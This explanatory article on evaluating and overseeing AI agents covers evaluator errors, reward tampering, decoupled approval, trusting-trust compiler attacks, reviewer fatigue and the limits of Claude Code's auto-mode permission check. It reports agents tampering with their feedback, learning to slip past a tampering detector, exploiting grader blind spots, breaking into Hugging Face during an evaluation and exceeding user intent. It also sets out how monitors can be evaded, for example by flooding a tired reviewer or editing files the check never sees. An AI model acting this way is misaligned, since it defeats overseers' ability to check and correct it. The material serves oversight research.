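A second task gave the same agent a goal that anyone could check by reading the page. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge accepted no bad changes on this task. When the agent judged its own changes, half of those it accepted still achieved nothing. In an earlier version of the experiment, which cut off part of the judge's input, 17% of the changes the judge accepted were bad.

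So a second model can be a good evaluator when the work itself contains evidence of whether the action succeeded. This fits the results of ReasoningBank, whose grader could see the final state of the web page. Before adding a second model, an owner can ask whether a careful reader could tell if the action worked from only the material that model would see.

The size of the effect in the first task is much less certain than its direction. It depends on weights that Park and Choi chose for the simulator. If testimonials had raised signups, the judge would have looked better. Park and Choi reply that real experiments on websites often contradict expert opinion, and that by some reports about two-thirds of plausible ideas fail to help. This evidence supports the general pattern but not the particular figures.

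They also changed their definition of a false acceptance after registering a draft of their plan. The draft counted only changes with exactly no effect. By that definition, all three evaluators score zero on the first task, because every bad change that the agent or the judge accepted lowered signups. The new definition is more sensible, since a decline is worse than no effect. The simulator's own score was guaranteed to be zero, because the system accepted a change only when the simulator showed a rise.

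### A perfect record on the wrong measure

In one cycle, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. The simulator counted seven more signups and so scored the change as an improvement. The judge rejected it because it would add unverified accounts. The table lists that rejection as a mistake, but an owner who wants real customers might well reject the change too.

The simulator meets the control and evidence requirements about as well as any evaluator could, but here it fails the measure requirement. The high rating for an unjustified refund was a similar failure. Park and Choi suggest adjusting the measure for quality or using several measures at once. A website owner could count only accounts still active after a month, but would then have to wait a month for the verdict.

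They also point out that a strict rule about results can reject useful work. Maintenance has no immediate effect on signups, and some good plans make things worse before they make them better.

### Readings from another room

In the website experiment, a separate network protected the evaluator. Some agents, such as the house robot in the shower, are harder to separate from their feedback. The robot learns the value of standing in the shower only while it is there, where its sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues call such a state *self-observing*. If the state produces a falsely high reward, the robot has no other reading to check it against.

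One remedy is *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent can learn the value of one state while it is in another. For example, a supervisor might carefully evaluate a past situation, or the agent might watch an expert choose where to go.

Their smallest example has two states, which we can picture as rooms A and B. Each room has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room gives corrupt readings. An ordinary agent reads 0 in room A and 1 in room B. An agent with decoupled feedback reads the rewards of both rooms while in either one, and gets 0 for A and 1 for B each time.

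| Agent | Readings taken in room A | Readings taken in room B | True rewards (A, B) that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A = 0 | B = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | (0, 1) |

The ordinary agent can rule out only (1, 0), because that would require both of its readings to be false. The decoupled agent knows that at most one room is corrupt, and any answer except (0, 1) would require both to be. It therefore knows that the true rewards are (0, 1).

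Two rooms are enough here only because their readings agree. If the robot instead read a reward of 1 for the shower while in the shower and 0 while in the kitchen, one room would be corrupt, but the robot couldn't tell which. A third reading, taken from the hall, would settle it by majority. In general, if up to *q* states can be corrupt, the agent can always learn the true reward of a state that it can observe from more than 2*q* states. One observation from a state known to be safe is also enough.

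The result assumes that corruption depends only on where the agent is. This is plausible for a broken sensor, but a supervisor with a consistent bias would give the same wrong answer wherever the agent asked. If every reading can be wrong in a consistent way, the No Free Lunch result applies again and the extra readings don't help.

Votes also count only if they come from different sources, which is the error-independence condition from the tests of self-graded memory in another form.

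### Asking about one action while taking another

Decoupling can also protect an agent's training when the agent can tamper with its own feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, had the agent choose two actions independently at each step. It carried out one and asked a supervisor to rate the other. The agent learned only from that rating, and only about the action being rated.

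An invented example shows why this works. An agent can either do its job, which deserves a rating of 5, or tamper with the rating system, which deserves a 1. Tampering adds 10 to the next rating.

| Action the agent asks about | Rating if the agent does its job | Rating if the agent tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job | 5 | 15 |
| Tamper | 1 | 11 |

An ordinary agent always asks about the action it has just taken. It gets 5 for doing its job and 11 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, all four combinations of action taken and action asked about occur. Whichever action the agent takes, asking about the job earns 4 more than asking about tampering, so it learns to do the job.

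Uesato and colleagues prove this for a standard training method called policy gradients. Let *k* be the action the agent asks about in state *s*, δ the true approval, *c* the amount that tampering adds, and π(*k* | *s*) the probability that the agent chooses *k*. On average, the update to the agent is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

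The term ∇log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction of change that makes *k* more likely, and these directions average to zero over the agent's own choices. Because *c* doesn't depend on *k*, its contribution also averages to zero.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could corrupt it by pushing a block. The table shows how often each agent tampered and how much true reward it collected.

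| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action just taken (two versions) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (two versions) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Feedback that the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the drop came from switching to approval, which covers an action's long-term consequences and so lets the agent ignore future ratings. An agent trained this way tampered when it happened to pass the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then removed about half or more of the remaining tampering. The 6% for protected feedback suggests that some of the rest was accidental.

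The detector's results are a reason for caution about the control requirement, because its success on one agent didn't carry over to another that was learning to get past it. The detector stopped 98% of episodes by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being stopped.

Decoupled approval rests on demanding assumptions. Tampering must shift all ratings in a state by the same amount, an assumption that fails if the agent persuades its supervisor to like one particular action. The supervisor must also know enough to judge an action by its eventual consequences. The experiment used a network trained on the true rewards as the supervisor, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the supervisor is wrong.

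### The compiler that hid its own fault

Software security has a well-known case of a compromised tool that could not be used to verify itself. The tool was a compiler, a program that turns human-readable source code into the machine instructions a computer runs. A new version of a compiler is often built with the old one.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack on this arrangement in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The attacker changes a compiler so that it recognizes two programs. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes to the new copy. The attacker then deletes the changes from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, and rebuilding the compiler from it will restore the attack, because the compromised compiler does the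 rebuilding.

Rebuilding the compiler is therefore as circular as asking the expenses agent to recheck its own grades.

David A. Wheeler proposed a way out in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), which uses a second compiler from a different origin:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new copy of the suspect compiler.
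2. Use the new copy to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler that is already in use.

The copy from step 1 will look different from the original because the second compiler translates code differently. But it should behave as the source code specifies, so in step 2 it should produce exactly what an honest original would produce from that source. If the compiler in use contains a hidden attack that isn't in the source, step 3 will show a difference.

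The second compiler must not share the suspect one's fault, but it doesn't have to be better, or even trustworthy in general. It can be old and slow, and it could contain a different attack, provided that attack doesn't affect this particular code. Finding a judge with different errors is much easier than finding a perfect one, and this is the main reason that circularity doesn't leave an owner helpless.

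The check works only if compiling the same source twice gives identical results and the comparison tool is sound. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since something as harmless as a stored date can cause one. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read the source to judge whether it is any good.

Such an exact comparison is rarely possible with AI agents. Two sound reviewers can write different assessments of the same contract, so a difference between the assessments proves little. For agents, the method works best on questions with one definite answer, such as which account received a payment.

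### Who evaluates the evaluator?

An outside evaluator can also be faulty, and so can a second evaluator that checks it. If every evaluator needed another to check it before anyone could rely on it, the checking would never end. But owners can test an evaluator without first proving it sound, much as Wheeler's method tests one compiler with another.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues at the company Centific examined passes that an automated benchmark for AI agents had already recorded. For each pass, they checked whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same result when rerun on the saved output, whether the answer came from work the agent really did, whether the agent's claim of success was true, and whether the result held up over five attempts.

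Only 19 of 84 recorded passes survived all four checks. On a second benchmark, 42% of 180 did. A recorded pass can also fail the checks because the grader can't be rerun or because the agent succeeds on only some attempts, so the rest weren't all wrong. But some recorded passes got zero when the same grader scored the same output again.

The four checks also provide less independent evidence than four separate checks would. Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that the check on the agent's claim uses the result of the repeated grading, so an error in that grading affects both checks. Running a grader twice can reveal inconsistent grading or a wrongly recorded result, but a grader with a fixed blind spot will give the same wrong answer both times.

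### Judging the judges

Going with the majority of several evaluators fails if most of them share a bias. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method, "judging the judges", for finding the reliable minority. The agent holds a few *axioms*, simple facts or safety rules that it can verify without asking anyone. From time to time it compares each evaluator's feedback with an axiom and lowers its trust in evaluators that contradict it.

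Every evaluator starts with the same weight. After a check, the agent updates the weight *w* of each evaluator by

$$w \leftarrow w \times e^{-\eta\,|y-z|}$$

Here *y* is the evaluator's rating, *z* is the value the axiom gives, and η controls how quickly trust changes. The agent then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 and learns from the weighted average of the ratings.

Even a modest difference in error quickly reduces the biased evaluators' influence. Suppose eight of ten evaluators are biased and miss the axiom by 1 point more than the truthful ones at each check. With η at 0.5, their share of the total weight falls from 80% to under 3% after ten checks.

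In one of their simulations, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal and has to avoid lava. A square with candy is worth nothing, but 80% of the evaluators rate it highly. The same evaluators rate stepping into lava at −1, when the true value is −50. The agent went to the candy whether it used the mean or the median of the ratings. The agent with an axiom about lava identified the evaluators that understated the danger, stopped relying on them, and learned to reach the goal.

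The method also worked on a simulated hopping robot whose evaluators mostly rewarded standing still. In a simpler test with ten options, agreement between evaluators was a good guide when only 20% of them were biased, but failed once a majority were. The axioms still worked when 80% were biased. When all the evaluators were biased, the agent correctly distrusted them all but had no evaluator left to learn from.

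These results hold under three main assumptions. The axioms must be right on average, at least some evaluators must be truthful, and the truthful ones must fit the axioms better than the biased ones by a clear margin. If the axiom signal is noisy, a strategic evaluator can keep its influence by limiting its bias to at most about twice the typical noise.

Assuming a clear margin leaves out evaluators that lie only where the owner can't check. In the grid, the same evaluators lied about both lava and candy, so a check on lava exposed them. An evaluator that lied only about candy would pass every check on lava and keep its weight. The measure requirement applies here too, because an evaluator that is honest on the questions an owner can check may not be honest on the ones that matter.

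Ghasemi and Crowley say that their main limitation is that people have to design the axioms by hand. The question of who judges the judges therefore becomes a question about who chose the axioms. That is still progress, since a person can examine a handful of simple rules far more easily than thousands of ratings. (People make mistakes as evaluators too, and their attention is expensive, which the next section takes up.)

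### Learning the evaluator's mistakes

An agent that learns from an evaluator's verdicts can also learn where the evaluator goes wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for agents that answer questions about things their developers can't observe. An honest agent gives the answer it thinks most likely to be true, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer the evaluator would accept as true.

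Suppose an agent learns to say whether code is correct, and its answers are graded against a human engineer's verdicts. The engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, which appears in 5% of the samples. An honest agent that knew the truth would earn full marks on only 95% of the samples, because the engineer would mark its correct warnings about that bug as wrong. An agent that predicted the engineer's verdict would earn full marks every time, so training that rewards high marks favors the second agent.

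Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every *robustly capable* agent is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable agent earns the most reward possible however its environment changes. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer's mistakes were fairly rare and followed no pattern, the agent couldn't exploit them, and the honest answer would still be its best choice.

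This gives agents a reason to find out how their evaluators work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

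Perfect feedback during training doesn't remove the danger. If the engineer labels every training sample correctly but would miss subtler bugs later, the honest agent and the evaluation simulator behave identically during training and differ only on the harder code that comes later. Friedl and colleagues prove that training which can't distinguish between equally capable agents *may* then produce the simulator. This result is weaker than the one about predictable mistakes, because it shows that the risk exists but not how large it is.

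Both proofs assume a simplified world in which the agent makes one kind of decision, each question asks for the value of one variable, and the agent and its developers understand the question in the same way. The evaluator always gives its honest best guess. The result about predictable mistakes also requires that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward. No existing agent is robustly capable in the strict sense, so that guarantee doesn't apply directly to current systems. But the incentive in the engineer's example exists whenever training rewards the agent for the evaluator's approval and the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern, even if the agent isn't robustly capable.

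The proofs also cover only training that relies on the agent's behavior, so they don't rule out methods that examine a model's internal states. Such methods might one day distinguish what a model believes from what it expects an evaluator to accept. Until they are reliable, an owner can make an evaluator's mistakes harder for the agent to learn by testing the evaluator on cases with known answers and correcting any patterns in its errors. For the expenses agent, the owner could put a few deliberately wrong payments through a test account to see which ones the evaluator misses.

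## How much human review is worth its cost?

The owner of the expenses agent could check every payment before it goes out and stop any that look wrong, but this takes time, interrupts other work and delays payments that are nearly all fine. This burden on useful work is called *friction*. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how much harm the review would prevent.

### The review rule

Review an action if

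$$p \times c \times L > k$$

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes through, and *k* is the cost of the review.

Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, and human review costs $2 per action. The expected loss without review is $10, so review is worth its cost only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of harmful actions. A reviewer who catches 13.6% prevents an average of $1.36 in losses per review, while one who catches 89% prevents $8.90. If the possible loss is $1 million instead, even the reviewer who catches 13.6% prevents an average of $136 per review.

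The cost of human review should include false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly stops one good action in 50 and each stop wastes $25 of work, false alarms add about 50 cents to the cost of each review. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every bad action but would be useless, because no good action would get through.

### What 1,053 testers caught

The two catch rates in the example come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports a study of the company's coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command, while in *auto mode* an automated check decides whether the command runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November.

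For the study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

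The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. In the $10,000 example, the value of a human review would fall from $1.70 to 50 cents over the session.

Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

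| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall, so people and the check tended to miss the same commands. Human review after the check would have stopped 6 more commands in 1,053. With the same 0.1% chance of harm, that review is worth about 6 cents if the loss is $10,000 and $5.70 if the loss is $1 million.

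In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove they are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a decision it wanted to make. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command and knew less about what it would damage. Developers might do better on their own projects. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this study either, so we can't tell from the 89% how much good work the check would have interrupted.

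The check also let through 11% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. Willison (2026) makes this point too in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent confirmation.

But users often don't do careful manual review. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. For those users, the check replaces very little review.

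### Approval fatigue

The fall from 17% to 5% is an example of *approval fatigue*, in which reviewers pay less attention as approval requests pile up. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust. If an agent counts each approval as a good verdict, its learned trust will rise even when the reviewer has stopped reading the requests.

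Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same pattern in public software projects. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

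This is weaker evidence of fatigue than the planted commands, because nobody knows how many of the approved changes were bad. The agents also received updates during the period. If their code improved, reviewers would be right to approve more changes and comment less.

Some reviewers also fail because the prompt doesn't give them the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, and even an attentive reviewer can't tell from the script's name what it will do.

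### When more review makes things worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The chance that the reviewer judges request number ℓ correctly is

$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\ 1-0.02\times\max(0,\ \ell-C)\big)$$

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before attention starts to drop. With *C* = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, right half the time at request 50, and right only 20% of the time from request 65 onwards.

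In the simulation, an automated guard scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent and sent the riskier ones to this reviewer. When the guard sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. The guard wrongly approved some dangerous actions, but the reviewer was less tired when checking the rest.

An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of harmless actions for review, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire.

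No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Turan acknowledges this and presents the model as a reason to run a human study. The curve is generous, since it starts at 100%, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17%.

The review rule therefore has to account for the reviewer's limited attention, because each request makes later ones less likely to be checked properly. Suppose a session has 100 actions. Ten of them each have a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, and the other 90 each have a 0.01% chance. The reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions during the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Reviewing only the ten risky actions costs $20 and prevents $170 of expected loss. Reviewing all 100, with the risky ones spread evenly through the session, costs $200 and prevents only about $120, so it would be the worse choice even if reviews were free.

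This only works if something can pick out the ten risky actions, and that job now often goes to an automated check.

### What the automated check sees

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, search them, and edit those inside the project folder without the check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model looks at it again and reasons before deciding.

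The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the check to approve an action, and the results of its tools because planted instructions usually arrive in them. When Anthropic left both in, the check did worse on a test of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. But with both removed, the check can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

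The second look reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but it raised the share of dangerous actions it missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of overeager behavior. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. The next section discusses the few kinds of action that are off limits to the check.

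It is harder to establish whether the check shares the agent's errors. The version in this article ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a Claude model was judging either another Claude model or a copy of itself. The check sees the action in a separate context, and Khullar and colleagues found that models are less lenient towards their own work in that setting. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger and then wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. An overeager agent makes the same mistake when it proposes the command, so the errors of the agent and the check are probably somewhat correlated.

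Anthropic calls the check "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Tests by outsiders

Two outside organizations tested auto mode for Anthropic before it became the default. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the result reflects the models' own resistance much more than the check's effectiveness.

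In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the check in April, before the August version. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were often vague, such as a request to cancel "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of the unsafe actions (81.0%) through.

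Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the check, because they were edits to files in the project folder. The check could block a command to cancel a colleague's job, but the agent could remove the same job by editing the file that listed it. The check let through 70.3% of the unsafe actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases close to the limit of what the user had allowed. Their setup also lacked some of the usual commands, which pushed the agent towards editing files. The test shows where the check is weak, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into those weaknesses.

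Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a different remedy in October. A command to delete old build files and recompile can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another, depending on a file the command calls. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container with no network access. It then gives a separate model a short report of what changed, and that model decides whether to keep or undo the changes.

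The evaluation used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 coding tasks, each with a specific danger. The other has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file, plus a safe version of each in which the tool is harmless. The table shows how often harm occurred and how often each system blocked the safe versions.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden tools | Safe versions blocked |
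|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The agent and the model that ran the check came from two different companies, neither of them Anthropic. The numbers therefore don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it, but a shared model can't explain the check's misses. The check had no information about what the tool would do. Without the report of effects, Caper's own judge blocked 61.8% of the safe versions, so the report greatly reduced false alarms, as well as reducing harm.

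Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent what its command changed and relies on the agent to undo any damage. The rate of harm from hidden tools was 35.3%, much lower than with no approval but more than four times Caper's rate. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Caper's inventors ran this comparison and built one of the two task sets. They ran each task only once, and no attacker tried to fool Caper. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the container. It could show what a script would do to the expenses records, but it couldn't take back a payment. Still, better evidence looks like a cheaper way to raise the catch rate than more requests. It would probably help human reviewers too, although Wu and colleagues didn't test any.

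### When can an agent ask less often?

Ideally, an agent would ask for help often at first and less often as it learned. Researchers have studied mathematically when this is safe. In their models, the agent can ask a *mentor* to choose its action, rather than asking a reviewer to approve one it has already chosen.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that faces a new situation in every round and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. A low average error rate isn't enough, so Plaut and colleagues require the agent's *total* extra risk, compared with the mentor's,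 to approach zero.

The paper's first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides situations into many sections, and the right action in each is unrelated to the right action in the others, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking in another. For example, suppose there are 1 million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest, where it is wrong about half the time. Under the proof's assumptions, each wrong guess has on average about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. With about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

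Requests can become rare without disaster if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn. In that case, Plaut and colleagues give a method for which the share of rounds with a request and the total extra risk both approach zero. The agent keeps a set of candidate rules for what the mentor would do and gives more weight to those that have predicted the mentor well. It asks on two occasions:

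- *At random.* In each round, the agent asks with a fixed probability, which keeps it learning which rules are right.
- *When the situation is unfamiliar.* The agent asks if the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it now has in mind. This limits how costly a mistake can be.

Requests may take a long time to become rare. The upper bound on requests depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for 1 million rounds is about 100,000 requests if one number is enough, but about 720,000 if it takes ten. An agent might need fewer, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

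The result relies on several assumptions. The agent must know a set of rules that includes the mentor's rule. For some sets of rules, the situations must also be somewhat random rather than chosen by an adversary. And advice about one situation must be nearly as good in a similar one, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. This last assumption can fail when a fraudulent invoice differs from a real one by one digit in the account number, unless the agent's measure of similarity treats that digit as a large difference.

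The guarantee is also only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor, and Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe. In their model, the mentor follows the same rule however often the agent asks. The model therefore leaves out approval fatigue, as in a person who catches 17% of dangerous commands at the start and 5% after 50 prompts.

### A more cautious agent

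*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has many possible models of the world and assigns each a probability. The agent selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, such as 95%, then picks the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

Suppose an agent has three models with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and can choose between two actions, A and B. The table shows how good each action would be under each model, from 0 to 1.

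| Model | Probability | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 10% | 0 | 0 |

With the share set at 85%, the agent considers the first two models and chooses B, because B's worst case is 0.5 and the other action's is 0.1. With the share at 95%, it also considers the third model. Both actions then have a worst case of 0, so the agent asks its mentor.

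The agent sometimes consults the mentor even when its worst case isn't 0. It draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It then consults the mentor if the modeled mentor would do better in the modeled world than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent asking its mentor approaches zero, while the agent's performance comes to at least match the mentor's. They also prove that, for a broad class of events, designers can make the agent cautious enough that it very probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before. The designers don't need to list those events in advance. But the guarantee no longer covers a kind of event once the mentor has caused it.

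These guarantees assume that the agent's set of models includes the true one and that its set of possible mentors includes the real mentor. In a complex world, the first assumption can require so many models that no computer could do the calculations. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

### Who decides when to ask?

In both designs, the agent itself calculates when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues' agent measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and Cohen and Hutter's agent consults its beliefs. The proofs assume that these calculations run as designed. If someone plants a rule in the expenses agent's memory that payments to a certain company are routine, the agent may see no reason to ask about them.

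The review rule has the same weakness if the agent supplies the numbers. A compromised agent with a record full of good self-grades would estimate a very low chance that its next payment causes harm, so under the rule no human would review it.

The random requests in Plaut and colleagues' method are a partial answer, because they don't depend on how familiar a situation seems. But a compromised agent could skip them, so the random draw has to happen outside the agent, in a system that the agent can't change and that covers all its actions. Ji and colleagues' result on file edits shows how easily such a system can miss some. For the expenses agent, the bank account is a better place to select payments for review than the agent's list of commands, because every payment has to go through the account.

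### Random audits

An owner who can review only a few actions can choose some of them at random. Suppose the owner audits 5% of payments, and an audit catches a bad payment 80% of the time. Each bad payment then has a 4% chance of being caught. An agent that makes 50 bad payments has about an 87% chance of getting caught, but one that makes a single bad payment will probably go undetected. Random audits are good at finding a repeated fault, such as a planted rule, but do little to prevent a one-time disaster.

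The owner can also use audits to estimate the numbers in the review rule. The share of audited payments that turn out to be bad is an estimate of the chance of harm, as long as the auditor checks evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The owner can estimate the catch rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and recording whether the reviewer stops it.

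Yu and colleagues suggest auditing the reviewers too. A second person could check long runs of approvals by one reviewer, and the team could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's changes. Yu and colleagues didn't test either measure.

### Reviewing plans

One plan can replace dozens of separate requests, and it shows what the agent is trying to do. A command to delete a folder may look normal on its own, but a plan that deletes customer records to fix a display problem is obviously wrong.

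The 39% rejection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch, because many rejections are probably about style or a misunderstood request. To fairly compare reviewing plans with reviewing single permissions, someone would have to put dangerous steps into plans and count how often reviewers noticed them.

An agent can also depart from an approved plan. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying inside their permitted workspace. An automated check can compare each action with the approved plan, which might reduce the mistakes about consent that Anthropic found.

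### Ten labels from an expert

Experts can also spend their time improving the automated evaluator. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) asked what ten expert verdicts would add. The agents handled customer service requests and operated simulated apps. The "expert" was the benchmark's answer key, so it was never wrong.

In one system, the agent's own model writes a small set of judges from public documents, such as the company's policy. The judges check both the record of the agent's work and what the work changed. If they reject an attempt, the agent tries once more. This raised the average success rate over five runs from 76.4% to 82.4% without any expert labels, although the gain was just short of statistical significance.

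Asgari and colleagues then used the ten labels in one of two ways. In the first, they used six labels to propose changes to how the judges' verdicts were combined and the other four to decide whether to accept them. In the second, they gave a different agent its first ten tasks, with correct verdicts attached, as a starting memory.

| Use of the ten labels | Without labels | With labels | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
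|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the evaluator | 82.4% | 84.4% | 2.0 points (0.2 to 3.8) |
| Starting the memory | 81.2% | 84.0% | 2.8 points (−4.6 to 10.2) |

The gain from memory is larger but could easily be chance. The gain from adjusting the evaluator is statistically significant, but the labels may not have caused all of it. The labels changed the evaluator only in the retail setting, one of five. Most of the average gain came from the app tasks, where the evaluators stayed as the model had written them. The comparison system wrote new evaluators for each run, so using one fixed set may have helped regardless of the labels.

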